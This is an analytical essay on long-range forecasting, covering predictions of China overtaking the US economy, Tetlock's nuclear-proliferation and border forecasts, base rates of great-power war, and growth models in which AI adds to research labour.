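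The boom of the 2000s had partly reflected high commodity prices and a weak dollar. Goldman Sachs' *BRICs Remain in the Fast Lane* (2011) warned that swings in exchange rates can change rankings temporarily. But Daly and Gedminas found that growth in 2010–2019 also fell short of the bank's 2011 projections, by an average of 0.6 percentage points a year. China and the United States matched the projections and India slightly beat them, while Russia and Brazil fell well short.

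### When China passes the United States

Forecasts of when China's economy will overtake America's at market exchange rates have moved back and forth by fifteen years. The last column of the table shows how much faster China's economy would have to grow than America's, on average and in dollars, to meet each date.

| Forecaster | Made in | China passes | China's size relative to the US at the time | Implied yearly gain |
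|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2003 | 2041 | 12% | 5.5% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2011 | 2026 | 41% | 5.6% |
| IHME | 2020 | 2035 | 71% | 2.3% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2022 | about 2035 | just under 80% | about 2% |

The 2011 forecast was accurate for most of a decade, because China gained about 5.5 per cent a year on the United States between 2010 and 2020. But between 2020 and 2025 the American economy grew by 44 per cent in dollars and China's by 30 per cent, leaving China at 64 per cent of America's size. China's output still grew faster than America's after inflation, but American prices rose quickly while Chinese prices barely moved, and the yuan didn't rise to make up the difference. The forecast for 2026 has failed, and the one for 2035 will come true only if China gains about 4.5 per cent a year on the United States for ten years.

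The usual mistake in the 2010s was to assume that China's gains on the United States would continue. Treating five years of American gains as permanent would be the opposite mistake, because neither period alone shows the long-run trend. The 2003 forecast was that China's economy would overtake America's in 2041. If China now gained 3 per cent a year on the United States, it would overtake at about that date, so the oldest of these forecasts may turn out to be the best.

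In 2020, Vollset and colleagues at IHME, the health research institute whose population forecasts are lower than the UN's, predicted that China would have the largest economy from 2035 and that the United States would regain first place in 2098. They expected the reversal because they projected that China's working-age population would fall by more than half over the century, while immigration would keep America's workforce from shrinking much.

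America could plausibly regain the lead after losing it to China, but the forecast date is far too precise. IHME's own interval for China's population in 2100 spans about a billion people. Even without that uncertainty, an error of 0.1 percentage points a year in relative growth adds up to 8 per cent over 78 years, which could move the date by decades or prevent America from regaining the lead at all. The forecast also depends on China taking the lead in the first place.

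Some forecasts of China's rise were far more extreme. In 2010, the economic historian Robert Fogel predicted that China's GDP would reach $123 trillion by 2040. Even at purchasing power parity, its GDP is now about $41 trillion and would have to triple in fifteen years to reach that level.

### The Global Trends reports

From 1997 to 2021 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies, published a *Global Trends* report every four or five years. Each looked fifteen to twenty years ahead and was meant to help incoming officials plan. The later editions described several scenarios. Those in *Global Trends 2030* (2012) ranged from stalled globalisation to close cooperation between China and the United States.

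These scenarios come without probabilities, so nobody can give them a Brier score. Earlier editions "presciently identified" pandemics and rising migration, according to the column *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. Such warnings help planners know which dangers to prepare for, but they are weaker evidence of forecasting skill, because a report that lists many dangers will usually include one that happens.

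The reports also made firmer claims that can be scored. *Global Trends 2030* forecast that China would have the largest economy a few years before 2030. At market exchange rates that now looks almost impossible, though at purchasing power parity it had happened by 2016. Pritchett and Summers calculated that the report's scenarios implied a rise in China's share of the world economy from 6.4 per cent in 2010 to between 17 and 23 per cent in 2030, and in India's from 1.8 per cent to between 6.5 and 7.9 per cent.

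The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* gives a total of $118 trillion for 2025, which makes China's share 16.6 per cent and India's 3.3 per cent. China looks on course for the bottom of its range, but this makes the forecast look better than it was, because at 2010 exchange rates China's share was already about 9 per cent. The scenarios projected that China's share would grow at least 2.7-fold in twenty years, and it has grown 1.8-fold in fifteen. India would have to double its share in five years to reach the bottom of its range, so even the lowest scenario was too optimistic about India.

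*Global Trends 2040*, published in March 2021, is the last edition. In August 2025 the office of Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation (ODNI, 2025) and cut the group that wrote the reports. The group had already drafted a 2025 edition, which the office rejected, saying that it broke professional standards to promote a political agenda. Former officials told The New York Times that material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. The government has lost its main public long-range forecast, a series that later researchers could have scored for accuracy.

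### Whether demography gave earlier warning

Demographers had signs of Soviet weakness while textbooks were still projecting Soviet success. Soviet infant mortality rose in the early 1970s, and the government stopped publishing the figures. In 1976 the French demographer Emmanuel Todd relied partly on those figures when he predicted that the Soviet system would break down within ten to thirty years. The Soviet Union collapsed fifteen years later. However, Todd's forecast is remembered because it was right, and demographers later argued that better registration of deaths in Central Asia explained part of the rise in infant mortality.

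Recent death rates gave warning of Soviet decline, but the UN's population projections did not, because they assumed that Soviet life expectancy would keep rising. Analysts in the 1970s could also foresee that the Soviet workforce would grow much more slowly in the 1980s, because birth rates had fallen in the 1960s. But slower workforce growth doesn't break up a state, and neither the death rates nor the workforce trend showed that the Soviet Union would end in 1991.

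For Japan the demographic warning was clearer. Fertility fell below replacement level in the mid-1970s, so by 1980 forecasters could calculate that the working-age population would stop growing in the 1990s. It peaked in 1995, a few years after many Westerners had expected Japan to dominate the world economy. Even so, ageing explains only part of Japan's slowdown. The working-age population grew by about 0.9 per cent a year in the 1980s and hardly at all in the 1990s. If labour's share of income is two thirds, that change would have cut yearly economic growth by about 0.6 percentage points, but growth fell by 2.2. The collapse of share and property prices after 1990 and the weak banks that resulted probably account for much of the rest, and no population forecast could have predicted them.

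China is the current test of these forecasts. Wilson and Purushothaman expected its economic growth to slow to 5 per cent by 2020, partly because its working-age population would decline. But this warning was too mild, since the UN still projected in 2015 that China's population would start to decline about a decade later than it did.

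## How wars, borders and the spread of nuclear weapons are forecast

People who forecast wars, border changes and new nuclear states give probabilities, because these events either happen or they don't. A forecast of the size of China's economy in 2075 can be nearly right, but a forecast of war between China and the United States can't. To judge the probabilities, researchers need many recorded forecasts and must wait for the outcomes. Only one systematic study has done this over as long as 25 years.

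### Twenty-five years of expert forecasts

Philip Tetlock collected these forecasts in 1988 and 1997 as a side project to his larger study of political experts. The last ones on weapons and borders ran to 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024). They chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance.

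In both years Tetlock asked how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if the country had carried out at least one verifiable test explosion. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible border changes, such as a secession in Sudan or a shift in the border between Russia and Ukraine.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock counted participants as specialists if the subject was a large part of their professional work. By that definition, there were four nuclear specialists in 1988, eleven in 1997, and nine border specialists. The others were well-educated generalists. Participants spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points. The scale was too coarse for rare events, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero.

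Three of the countries became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The naive rule gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event later happened. Nobody could have known that share beforehand, so the rule has an advantage over the forecasters.

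| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, naive rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, naive rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists' 25-year forecasts had half the error of the naive rule and much less error than generalists' forecasts. When forecasters gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance of getting nuclear weapons, specialists were wrong 23 per cent of the time and generalists 45 per cent. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, and over 25 years neither group did much better than the naive rule. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy on both subjects, most of all over 25 years.

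### What the AUC measures

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), their answer to three published replies, Tetlock's team also used the area under the curve, or AUC. If a government acts whenever the forecast probability that a country will go nuclear reaches some threshold, lowering that threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots, for every threshold, the share of real cases caught against the share of other cases that raise false alarms. At a threshold of 30 per cent, the specialists' five-year forecasts would have caught 82 per cent of the real cases and raised a false alarm in 4 per cent of the others.

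The AUC is also the chance that the forecast was higher for a randomly chosen case in which the event happened than for a randomly chosen case in which it didn't, with ties counting as half. Suppose a forecaster gives 70 and 40 per cent to two countries that later get the bomb, and 50, 10 and 0 per cent to three that don't. Pairing each country that gets the bomb with each that doesn't gives six pairs. The forecaster ranks five correctly, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

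On nuclear weapons, the specialists' AUC was 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25 years, while the generalists' AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75 for both groups.

High scores are easier to get when events are rare, so a score of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks. Suppose the forecaster above also answers for three countries that nobody expects to build a bomb, such as Norway, and gives each of them zero. The forecaster now ranks 11 of 12 pairs correctly and the AUC rises to 0.92, with no better judgment about the difficult cases. Tetlock and colleagues accept this point, writing that the value of expertise would have fallen close to zero if every question had been as hard as Iran. The specialists gave the actual outcome a probability above 50 per cent in 96 per cent of their nuclear forecasts, but someone who always said "no" would have been right about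 92 per cent of the time.

The AUC also ignores how far apart the forecasts are. These are some of the average 25-year forecasts, in per cent:

| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| India | 75 | 54 |
| North Korea | 72 | 52 |
| Pakistan | 71 | 51 |
| Iran | 52 | 46 |
| Iraq | 37 | 49 |
| Saudi Arabia | 6 | 14 |
| Taiwan | 1 | 7 |

Both groups' average forecasts ranked the three countries that got the bomb highest. But the specialists put Pakistan 19 points above Iran, while the generalists put it only two points above Iraq. The specialists' forecasts would have been much more useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

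All of this evidence comes from three countries. Pakistan tested its bombs within weeks of India and largely in response, so there were perhaps only two independent events. The specialists may be as good as their scores suggest, but a study with so few events can't show that reliably.

### Why specialists did better on weapons than on borders

In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023), one of the replies, Poast attributes specialists' advantage in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons to their technical knowledge. Someone who follows Iran's nuclear programme in the news will miss important details and overestimate how easy it is to build a weapon. Border disputes take less technical knowledge to understand, so specialists have less of an advantage in forecasting them. In another reply, *What is predictable?* (2024), Treisman argues that expertise helps most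 when an event has regular causes that are not obvious to everyone, and that borders change for too many different reasons for it to help much.

Solingen suggests in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?* (2024) that the generalists relied on a simple theory that states can't trust their protectors for ever, so any threatened state that can build a bomb eventually will. The forecasts mostly fit this explanation. Generalists thought Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia were more likely to build a bomb than specialists did, and none of these countries built one. The generalists left out what held them back, including domestic politics and the threat of sanctions.

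Poast also doubts that yes-or-no forecasts are the right ones to collect, because good theories make conditional predictions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war, assuming that NATO, the Western military alliance, would dissolve. Many people count this as a failure, but NATO expanded instead, and Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate. That is too generous, because nobody can tell whether the prediction was right when its condition was never met. Conditional forecasts are useful to governments choosing between policies, but researchers can score them only when the condition is met.

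Tetlock's team could only estimate accuracy at fifty years by fitting a curve to the Brier scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extending it. On that curve, the error for border forecasts reaches 0.25 just after fifty years, the same score as always saying 50 per cent. Nuclear specialists would still do much better than that after a century. A curve fitted to three horizons is weak evidence, particularly when it covers a single period of history.

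In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists put it at 11 per cent within 25 years and 29 per cent within 50, and generalists at 18 and 30 per cent. No one has used one, so the specialists have the better score so far, though a single use before 2022 would have reversed that ranking.

### The base rate of great-power war

For wars between great powers there is no comparable record of expert forecasts, so most forecasters start from the base rate, meaning how often such wars have happened in the past. If the chance of a war is the same every year, p, and the years are independent, then

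chance of at least one war in T years = 1 − (1 − p)^T

If great-power wars occur once a century on average, the annual probability of one is 1 per cent, and the chance of at least one within fifty years is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39 per cent. At half that rate, the chance is 22 per cent.

Great powers have not fought each other directly for about eighty years, or for 73 if we count the Korean War, in which American soldiers fought Chinese soldiers. The table shows how likely eighty years without a great-power war would be, depending on how often such wars occur.

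| Wars per century | Chance of a war within 50 years | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 67% |
| 1 | 39% | 45% |
| 2 | 64% | 20% |
| 3.7 | 85% | 5% |

Statisticians usually reject a rate only if it makes the observed record less than 5 per cent likely. By that standard, eighty years of peace rule out only rates above 3.7 wars per century. A rate of two per century, which is not ruled out, would make a war by 2076 more likely than not.

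The peaceful years lower the odds of war a little. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking that one war per century and one war every four centuries are equally plausible rates. That implies a 26 per cent chance of a war within fifty years. Eighty years of peace are nearly twice as likely at the lower rate, so the forecaster should now give that rate a weight of about 65 per cent, which reduces the chance of a war in the next fifty years to 22 per cent.

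The constant yearly chance is also an assumption. According to *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023), the gaps between conflicts from 1814 to 2014 follow a power law, in which short gaps are common and a few are extremely long. If that holds for a pair of states, their yearly risk of conflict after eighty years of peace is a quarter of what it was after twenty. Eighty years of peace between France and Germany would then be stronger evidence of a low risk than the constant-rate formula suggests.

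### Whether war is declining

Researchers also disagree about whether the base rate of war has fallen. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war has declined, and credited trade and effective government for much of the decline. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested part of this claim in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), using the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003.

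Clauset's model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a meteorologist who studied war. In the model, new wars begin at a constant average rate, about one every two years. Their sizes follow a power law, so most wars are small and a very few are enormous. Clauset classed the deadliest quarter of wars, those that killed at least 26,625 soldiers, as large. On average, a large war began every 6.2 years between 1823 and 1939 and every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003, so the rate seems to have halved.

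To test whether chance could explain this, Clauset simulated many histories, keeping the date of every war but drawing its size at random from the historical list. In 62 per cent of them, there was a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, which is as peaceful as the period after 1940. The stretch could fall anywhere in the simulated history, which makes one easier to find. If large wars arrive at random at their average rate for the whole period, the chance that one particular 64-year stretch has so few is about 15 per cent, which is still too high to rule out luck.

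Clauset calculated that the post-1940 pattern would have to last about another century before it clearly showed a change. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller similarly argued in 2013 that people would have to wait 150 years after the last major war to tell, according to Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?* Both dates fall after 2090, so the period covered by a fifty-year forecast made today will end before the dispute is settled. In Clauset's model, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century, or about 25 per cent in fifty years.

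Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* (2019) argues more broadly against a decline in war. He told the Modern War Institute at West Point that there is no "long-term decline of war, regardless of how you measure it". By his figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the rate at which states start conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, objects that Braumoeller attacks a claim Pinker never made. Pinker describes an uneven decline that came mostly after 1945 and could reverse, and a long rise followed by a sharp fall doesn't contradict that.

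Part of the disagreement is about what to divide by. Pinker divides deaths by world population, which grew about sixfold over Clauset's period, so a war at the end of the period counts for about a sixth as much as one at the start with the same death toll. Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states also makes war appear to decline as the number of states grows. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs and 200 states form 19,900, so the rate of war per pair would fall by 94 per cent even if the number of wars stayed the same. Clauset uses absolute numbers because there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. Pinker's measure is still the better one for estimating a person's chance of dying in a war.

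Other statisticians do find a change. In a change-point analysis, they split a series of wars at each possible year, fit separate models to the wars before and after it, and keep the split that improves the fit most. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) reports one such analysis of battle deaths that puts the break at 1950. But *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists other candidates from earlier studies, including 1910, 1965 and 1994. The analysis in *Pi-Change* (2026) supports a fall in the deadliness of large conflicts over the past 80 years, but it used an algorithm set in advance to expect breaks in 1914 and 1939, which makes breaks easier to find in those years.

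These findings are compatible with Clauset's. He shows that luck could explain the record, but his test is so weak that it would probably miss a real halving of the rate. A forecaster can therefore reasonably use any rate from half the old one up to the old one itself, which gives a 22 to 39 per cent chance of war in the example above.

The evidence that war is in decline is strongest for wars between great powers. *Is War in Decline?* (2025), a review of the research, finds that these have become rarer since 1945, though war in general may not have. *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025), which uses data from 1495 onwards, finds that the decline in Western Europe began well before 1945, so nuclear weapons can't be the whole explanation there. But a trend among Western European states is weak evidence about war between China and the United States.

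Long periods of peace have misled people before. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who wrote in the 1850s that wars were clearly becoming less frequent. His evidence was Britain's nearly forty years of peace before the Crimean War. The First World War began about sixty years later.

The latest figures don't fit a general decline in armed conflict. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish university project, counted 65 active conflicts in 2025, according to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows*. Eight were between states, twice as many as in 2024 and the most since the series began in 1946. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, counts six conflicts between states, up from three, and notes that a full-scale war with Iran began in February 2026. None of the conflicts in 2025 was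 a direct war between two great powers.

### Rising powers and war

A base rate assigns every year the same risk of great-power war, but some theories imply that the risk is higher at particular times. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958 that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leading state. Because of this idea, called power-transition theory, people who study war are interested in forecasts of when China will overtake the United States.

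Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980) on the strongest states and their main rivals since 1860. They found no wars in the ten cases where neither state was overtaking the other, and five wars in the ten cases where one was. If overtaking made no difference, all five wars would fall in the second group less than 2 per cent of the time. But pairs of states that fight in the same world war are not independent cases, so the evidence is weaker than this calculation implies.

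Graham Allison reached a higher figure in *Destined for War* (2017), finding that 12 of 16 rivalries between a rising and a ruling power over five centuries ended in war. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about half to more than nine in ten. The figure also depends on which rivalries Allison chose to include. Both rivalries that began after 1940 ended without war, which suggests that the older cases may be a poor guide to future ones.

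The theory is also hard to apply to the present. Whether and when China overtakes the United States depends on the measure and the forecaster, so analysts can't tell whether the dangerous period is past, present or still to come. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue in *Danger Zone* (2022) that a rising power is most dangerous when its growth stalls, because its leaders may act before their position weakens. If both theories are right, the risk of war rises whether or not China catches up, and neither theory helps much in choosing between forecasts of China's growth.

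### Young and old populations

Age structure could be a more useful predictor of war, because demographers can project it decades ahead. Henrik Urdal estimated in *A Clash of Generations?* (2006) that each extra percentage point of 15- to 24-year-olds in the adult population raises the risk of internal armed conflict by about 4 per cent. At that rate, a country where this age group makes up 35 per cent of adults has twice the risk of one where it makes up 17 per cent. The usual explanation is that young men without jobs have less to lose by joining a rebellion.

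Young countries also tend to be poor and badly governed, and researchers can only partly separate the effects of age, poverty and bad government. Malawi and Zambia have had very young populations since independence without a civil war. Even a doubled risk is low in any one year. If an older country has a 1 per cent chance of a new conflict each year, a young one has a 2 per cent chance, which gives it a 55 per cent chance of going thirty years without one (0.98^30).

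Mark Haas argued in 2007 that ageing would bring a "geriatric peace" among great powers, because the cost of supporting old people would leave less money for armies. Deborah Jordan Brooks and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Demographic Transition Theory of War* that the oldest societies are the most peaceful. But most old societies have been rich democracies allied with the United States, and their wealth, democracy or alliances might explain why they have been peaceful. Russia is a clear counterexample. Its median age was about 40 when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the invasion led to Europe's largest war since 1945. Both countries were ageing and had birth rates far below replacement.

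### Simulating civil conflict to 2050

Håvard Hegre and colleagues (2013) combined age structure with other slow-moving causes in *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050*. They worked in three steps:

1. From data for 1970–2009, they estimated the chance that a country moves in a given year between no conflict, minor conflict and major conflict, where major means at least 1,000 battle deaths. The chance depends on population size, infant mortality, the share of young people, education, oil, ethnic divisions, recent conflict and conflict in neighbouring countries.
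2. They took projections of population, education and similar variables to 2050 from the UN and IIASA.
3. For every country, they drew next year's condition at random using these chances, updated the conflict history and the neighbours, and repeated this until 2050. They ran the simulation many times and averaged the results.

A simplified version shows why development affects the result so much. Suppose a peaceful country has a 3 per cent chance of falling into conflict each year, and a country in conflict has a 20 per cent chance of ending it. In the long run, 13 per cent of countries are in conflict (3 ÷ (3 + 20)). If better health and schooling halve the chance of falling into conflict, the share drops to 7 per cent.

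Hegre and colleagues forecast a fall of about that size in the share of countries with internal conflict, from 15 per cent in 2009 to 7 per cent in 2050. They expected the strongest decline in Western Asia and North Africa. When they fitted the model to data up to 2000 and tested it on 2007–2009, its AUC was 0.94.

The opposite has happened so far. A straight line between the two figures gives about 12 per cent of countries in conflict in 2024. The Uppsala data list 36 countries, or about 18 per cent, including a few whose only conflict was with another state. Syria, Libya, Yemen and Iraq all had major wars in the decade after 2010, in the region where the model expected the greatest improvement. The simulation gives probabilities, so one bad decade doesn't refute it, and the forecast still has 24 years to run. But its predictors change slowly, and none could show that protests across the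 Arab world would turn into civil wars.

This did not show up in the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks countries by risk. Ranking them is fairly easy for civil war, because most conflicts last for years or return to the same places. A model can rank countries well and still be far off about how many will be at war.

### AI systems as forecasters

When a crisis breaks out, the odds of war now often appear first on prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus (Rao, *Revenge of the Experts*, 2026). AI systems answer the same kinds of question, and on Metaculus they have almost caught up with professional forecasters. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

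The questions in that comparison ran from May to August, and skill at forecasting a few months ahead may not carry over to decades. Old long-range questions aren't a fair test for an AI system trained on recent text, because it has already read about the Indian tests of 1998 and the war in Syria. Researchers could train a system only on text from before some past date, but they would still need many independent events, and Tetlock's 25 years of nuclear forecasts covered three events. Tetlock's team has suggested a follow-up tournament for 2024–2049. AI systems could enter it, but their 25-year forecasts couldn't be scored until 2049.

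## Population, ideas and growth when machines can do research

AI may also change the things that forecasters project. In its projections for 2075, Goldman Sachs assumes that technology in the leading economy will keep improving at a steady pace, but does not explain why. Growth economists say that technology improves because people have ideas, so a world with fewer people should progress more slowly. If machines can do research, a smaller population may slow progress less.

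### Why more people means more ideas

Most goods serve one user at a time, but any number of people can use an idea at once. In the San Francisco Fed talk *Chad Jones* (2025), Stanford growth economist Charles Jones explains that making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, whereas one new idea can help all of them. Living standards therefore depend on the total number of ideas, which depends on how many people are looking for them.

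Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, writes this as

```
growth rate of A = α × N^λ ÷ A^β
```

Here A is productivity (standing for the stock of ideas), N is the number of people, and α is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much is gained by adding people and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

For productivity to grow at a steady rate g, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so N^λ must grow as fast as A^β. If the population grows at rate n, the two grow at λ × n and β × g. Setting these equal gives

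g = (λ ÷ β) × n

so long-run growth is proportional to population growth. Case studies of research in different industries suggest a λ of 1 with a β of about 3, or a λ of 0.75 with a β of about 2. Long-run growth is then a little over a third of population growth at most. With a β of 3, a doubling of productivity makes further growth eight times as hard (2³), so keeping up the same pace takes eight times as many people.

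American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, much faster than this formula implies. Jones's explanation, as reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024), is that population growth supplied only about 0.3 of those 2 percentage points, and the rest came from better education, better use of talent and a rising share of people doing research. None of these gains can continue for ever, but China and India still have many people who could become researchers, and over fifty years that may matter more than birth rates.

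The claim that ideas get harder to find is also disputed. Almeida and colleagues cite a study by Klüppel and Knott, who found that existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier. Klüppel and Knott agree that research has become less productive, but suspect the reason is that companies now manage it worse. Another objection is that the equation counts researchers but ignores their talent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that a standard model of this kind implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early language models.

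### An empty planet or an expanding cosmos

Jones then considers a population that shrinks for ever. With fewer people, the number of new ideas found each year falls towards zero. Productivity rises towards a ceiling while the population dwindles, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet.

The table shows income per person relative to today, calculated from Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 3. Productivity growth starts at 1 per cent a year.

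| Population | After 50 years | After 200 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | 1.43 | 2.72 | grows 0.33% a year |
| Stays constant | 1.36 | 1.91 | rises ever more slowly |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 1.30 | 1.53 | stops at 1.59 |

With the other pair of estimates the ceiling is 1.9, and it would be 2.7 if ideas did not get harder to find at all. After fifty years, a growing population is only 10 per cent richer per person than a shrinking one. Even a permanent decline that started today, decades earlier than the UN expects, would therefore have little effect on incomes by 2076.

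Jones's other outcome, the Expanding Cosmos, appears in a version of the model where parents choose how many children to have. They weigh the pleasure of children against the time children take, but ignore the ideas those children might have, which would benefit everyone. In Jones's example, parents spend an eighth of their time on children and the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year. A planner who counted the ideas would choose population growth of 1.16 per cent a year, and income per person would then grow by 0.43 per cent a year for ever.

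The planner can also act too late. Once productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1 per cent a year, the stock of knowledge is so large relative to the population that an extra child's ideas hardly add to it. The planner then values children little more than parents do, and even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet.

The Expanding Cosmos is hard to take literally, because people would have to spend 46 per cent of their time raising children. Jones says the results are not a forecast, and names AI as one thing that could keep living standards rising while the population falls.

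### The case for worrying about depopulation

The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in *After the Spike* that the world should try to stop its population from shrinking. They call sustained global depopulation "a likely possibility", because birth rates could stay below replacement level. A smaller population produces fewer ideas and has fewer people to share fixed costs. If a medicine costs $1 billion to develop and a million patients need it, each must pay $1,000 to cover that cost. With half as many patients, each must pay $2,000, and a company may not develop the medicine.

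In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill worries that growth could stop when people can already engineer deadly pathogens but have not yet developed good defences. A 0.1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe would add up to about 10 per cent over a century of stagnation and 63 per cent over a thousand years. The argument holds only if both the stagnation and the danger last that long. But stagnation would also slow the invention of new weapons, and a society could keep improving its defences against the old ones.

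The economist Robin Hanson thinks that the pace of innovation depends on the size of the economy, so a shrinking economy will nearly stop innovating. If innovation is proportional to the size of the economy, and the economy shrinks by 1 per cent a year, all future innovation adds up to 100 years' worth at today's pace (1 ÷ 0.01). At 2 per cent a year, it adds up to 50 years' worth. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Hanson's summary, "Population decline implies innovation decline", and suggests a delay of about 25 years between the two, roughly the time a child needs to grow up and start contributing.

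But an economy can grow while its population shrinks. Japan's output has risen by about 10 per cent since 2003 with a falling population. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) models an economy in which output can also outpace a declining population if research raises productivity enough. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger for a world that has been losing people for a century than for one whose population has just peaked.

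### Counting machines as researchers

People who think automation makes these worries moot replace N, the number of people, in Jones's equation with total research labour, human and artificial. Companies can run as many copies of an AI researcher as their computers allow, so total research labour can grow while the number of people falls.

How much this helps depends on whether AI increases research once or keeps increasing it. The table applies the same equation as before to a population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year.

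| Role of AI in research | Income after 50 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | stops at 1.59 |
| Makes every researcher four times as productive, once | 1.79 | stops at 2.35 |
| Matches human research today, then grows 10% a year | 3.6 | grows 3.3% a year |

A single improvement in AI raises the ceiling, but only continued growth in AI research labour removes it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes two ways AI adds to research. More capable systems can do a larger share of the tasks, while more efficient systems do more work with the same computers, which has the same effect as an increase in the number of automated researchers.

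MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse work through a much faster case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). With a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, they calculate that productivity could rise about 50-fold in the decade after AI matches human research effort. That is more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. In the equation, a rise this large requires research labour to grow about fivefold every year. If it grew fivefold over the whole decade, productivity would rise by a fifth to a third.

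Growth can also reinforce itself, because higher output pays for more computers, which do more research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models this loop and shows where a shortage of people, computing power or data can break it.

Almeida and colleagues doubted that any of this was close. In their simulations, AI set off a growth explosion only under unlikely combinations of assumptions. But their January 2024 paper left out artificial general intelligence, which they placed in "the realms of science fiction". That omission is now the weakest part of their argument, since AI companies already report that their systems speed up their research.

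### The tasks that still need people

Adding the number of AI researchers to the number of human ones assumes that machines can do everything a researcher does. If people still have to do some of the work, progress depends on how fast they can do it.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much this matters. He treats research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, with limited scope for doing more of one to make up for less of another. At the strength of bottleneck he considers typical, the result for perfect AI is simple:

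speed-up = 1 ÷ s²

where s is the share of today's research spending that goes to tasks AI doesn't improve. The square has two causes. When the AI tasks cost almost nothing, the whole budget can go to the remaining ones, which multiplies the work on them by 1 ÷ s. The project also no longer waits for the AI tasks, which gives the same factor again.

People's work accounts for about two thirds of research spending, and equipment and materials for the rest. If AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks and also makes all the equipment perfect, s is 0.5 and research goes four times as fast. Telescopes and centrifuges won't become perfect, though, so in the last column half of the spending on equipment and materials goes to things that AI can't improve.

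| Human research tasks AI takes over | Speed-up, all equipment perfect | Speed-up, half of equipment unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| 99% | 22,500 | 33 |

Raising automation from 90 to 99 per cent makes a hundredfold difference in one column and less than a twofold difference in the other. The larger numbers are plausible in mathematics and software, where research needs little equipment. In drug development, laboratory work and clinical trials limit how fast research can go.

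With an 18-fold speed-up and a population falling by 1 per cent a year, incomes in Charles Jones's equation would rise 2.8-fold in fifty years. That is about 2 per cent a year, the rate at which American incomes have grown since the nineteenth century. On these assumptions, AI that did 90 per cent of human research would roughly make up for ideas becoming harder to find and for the shrinking population, but growth would still fade later.

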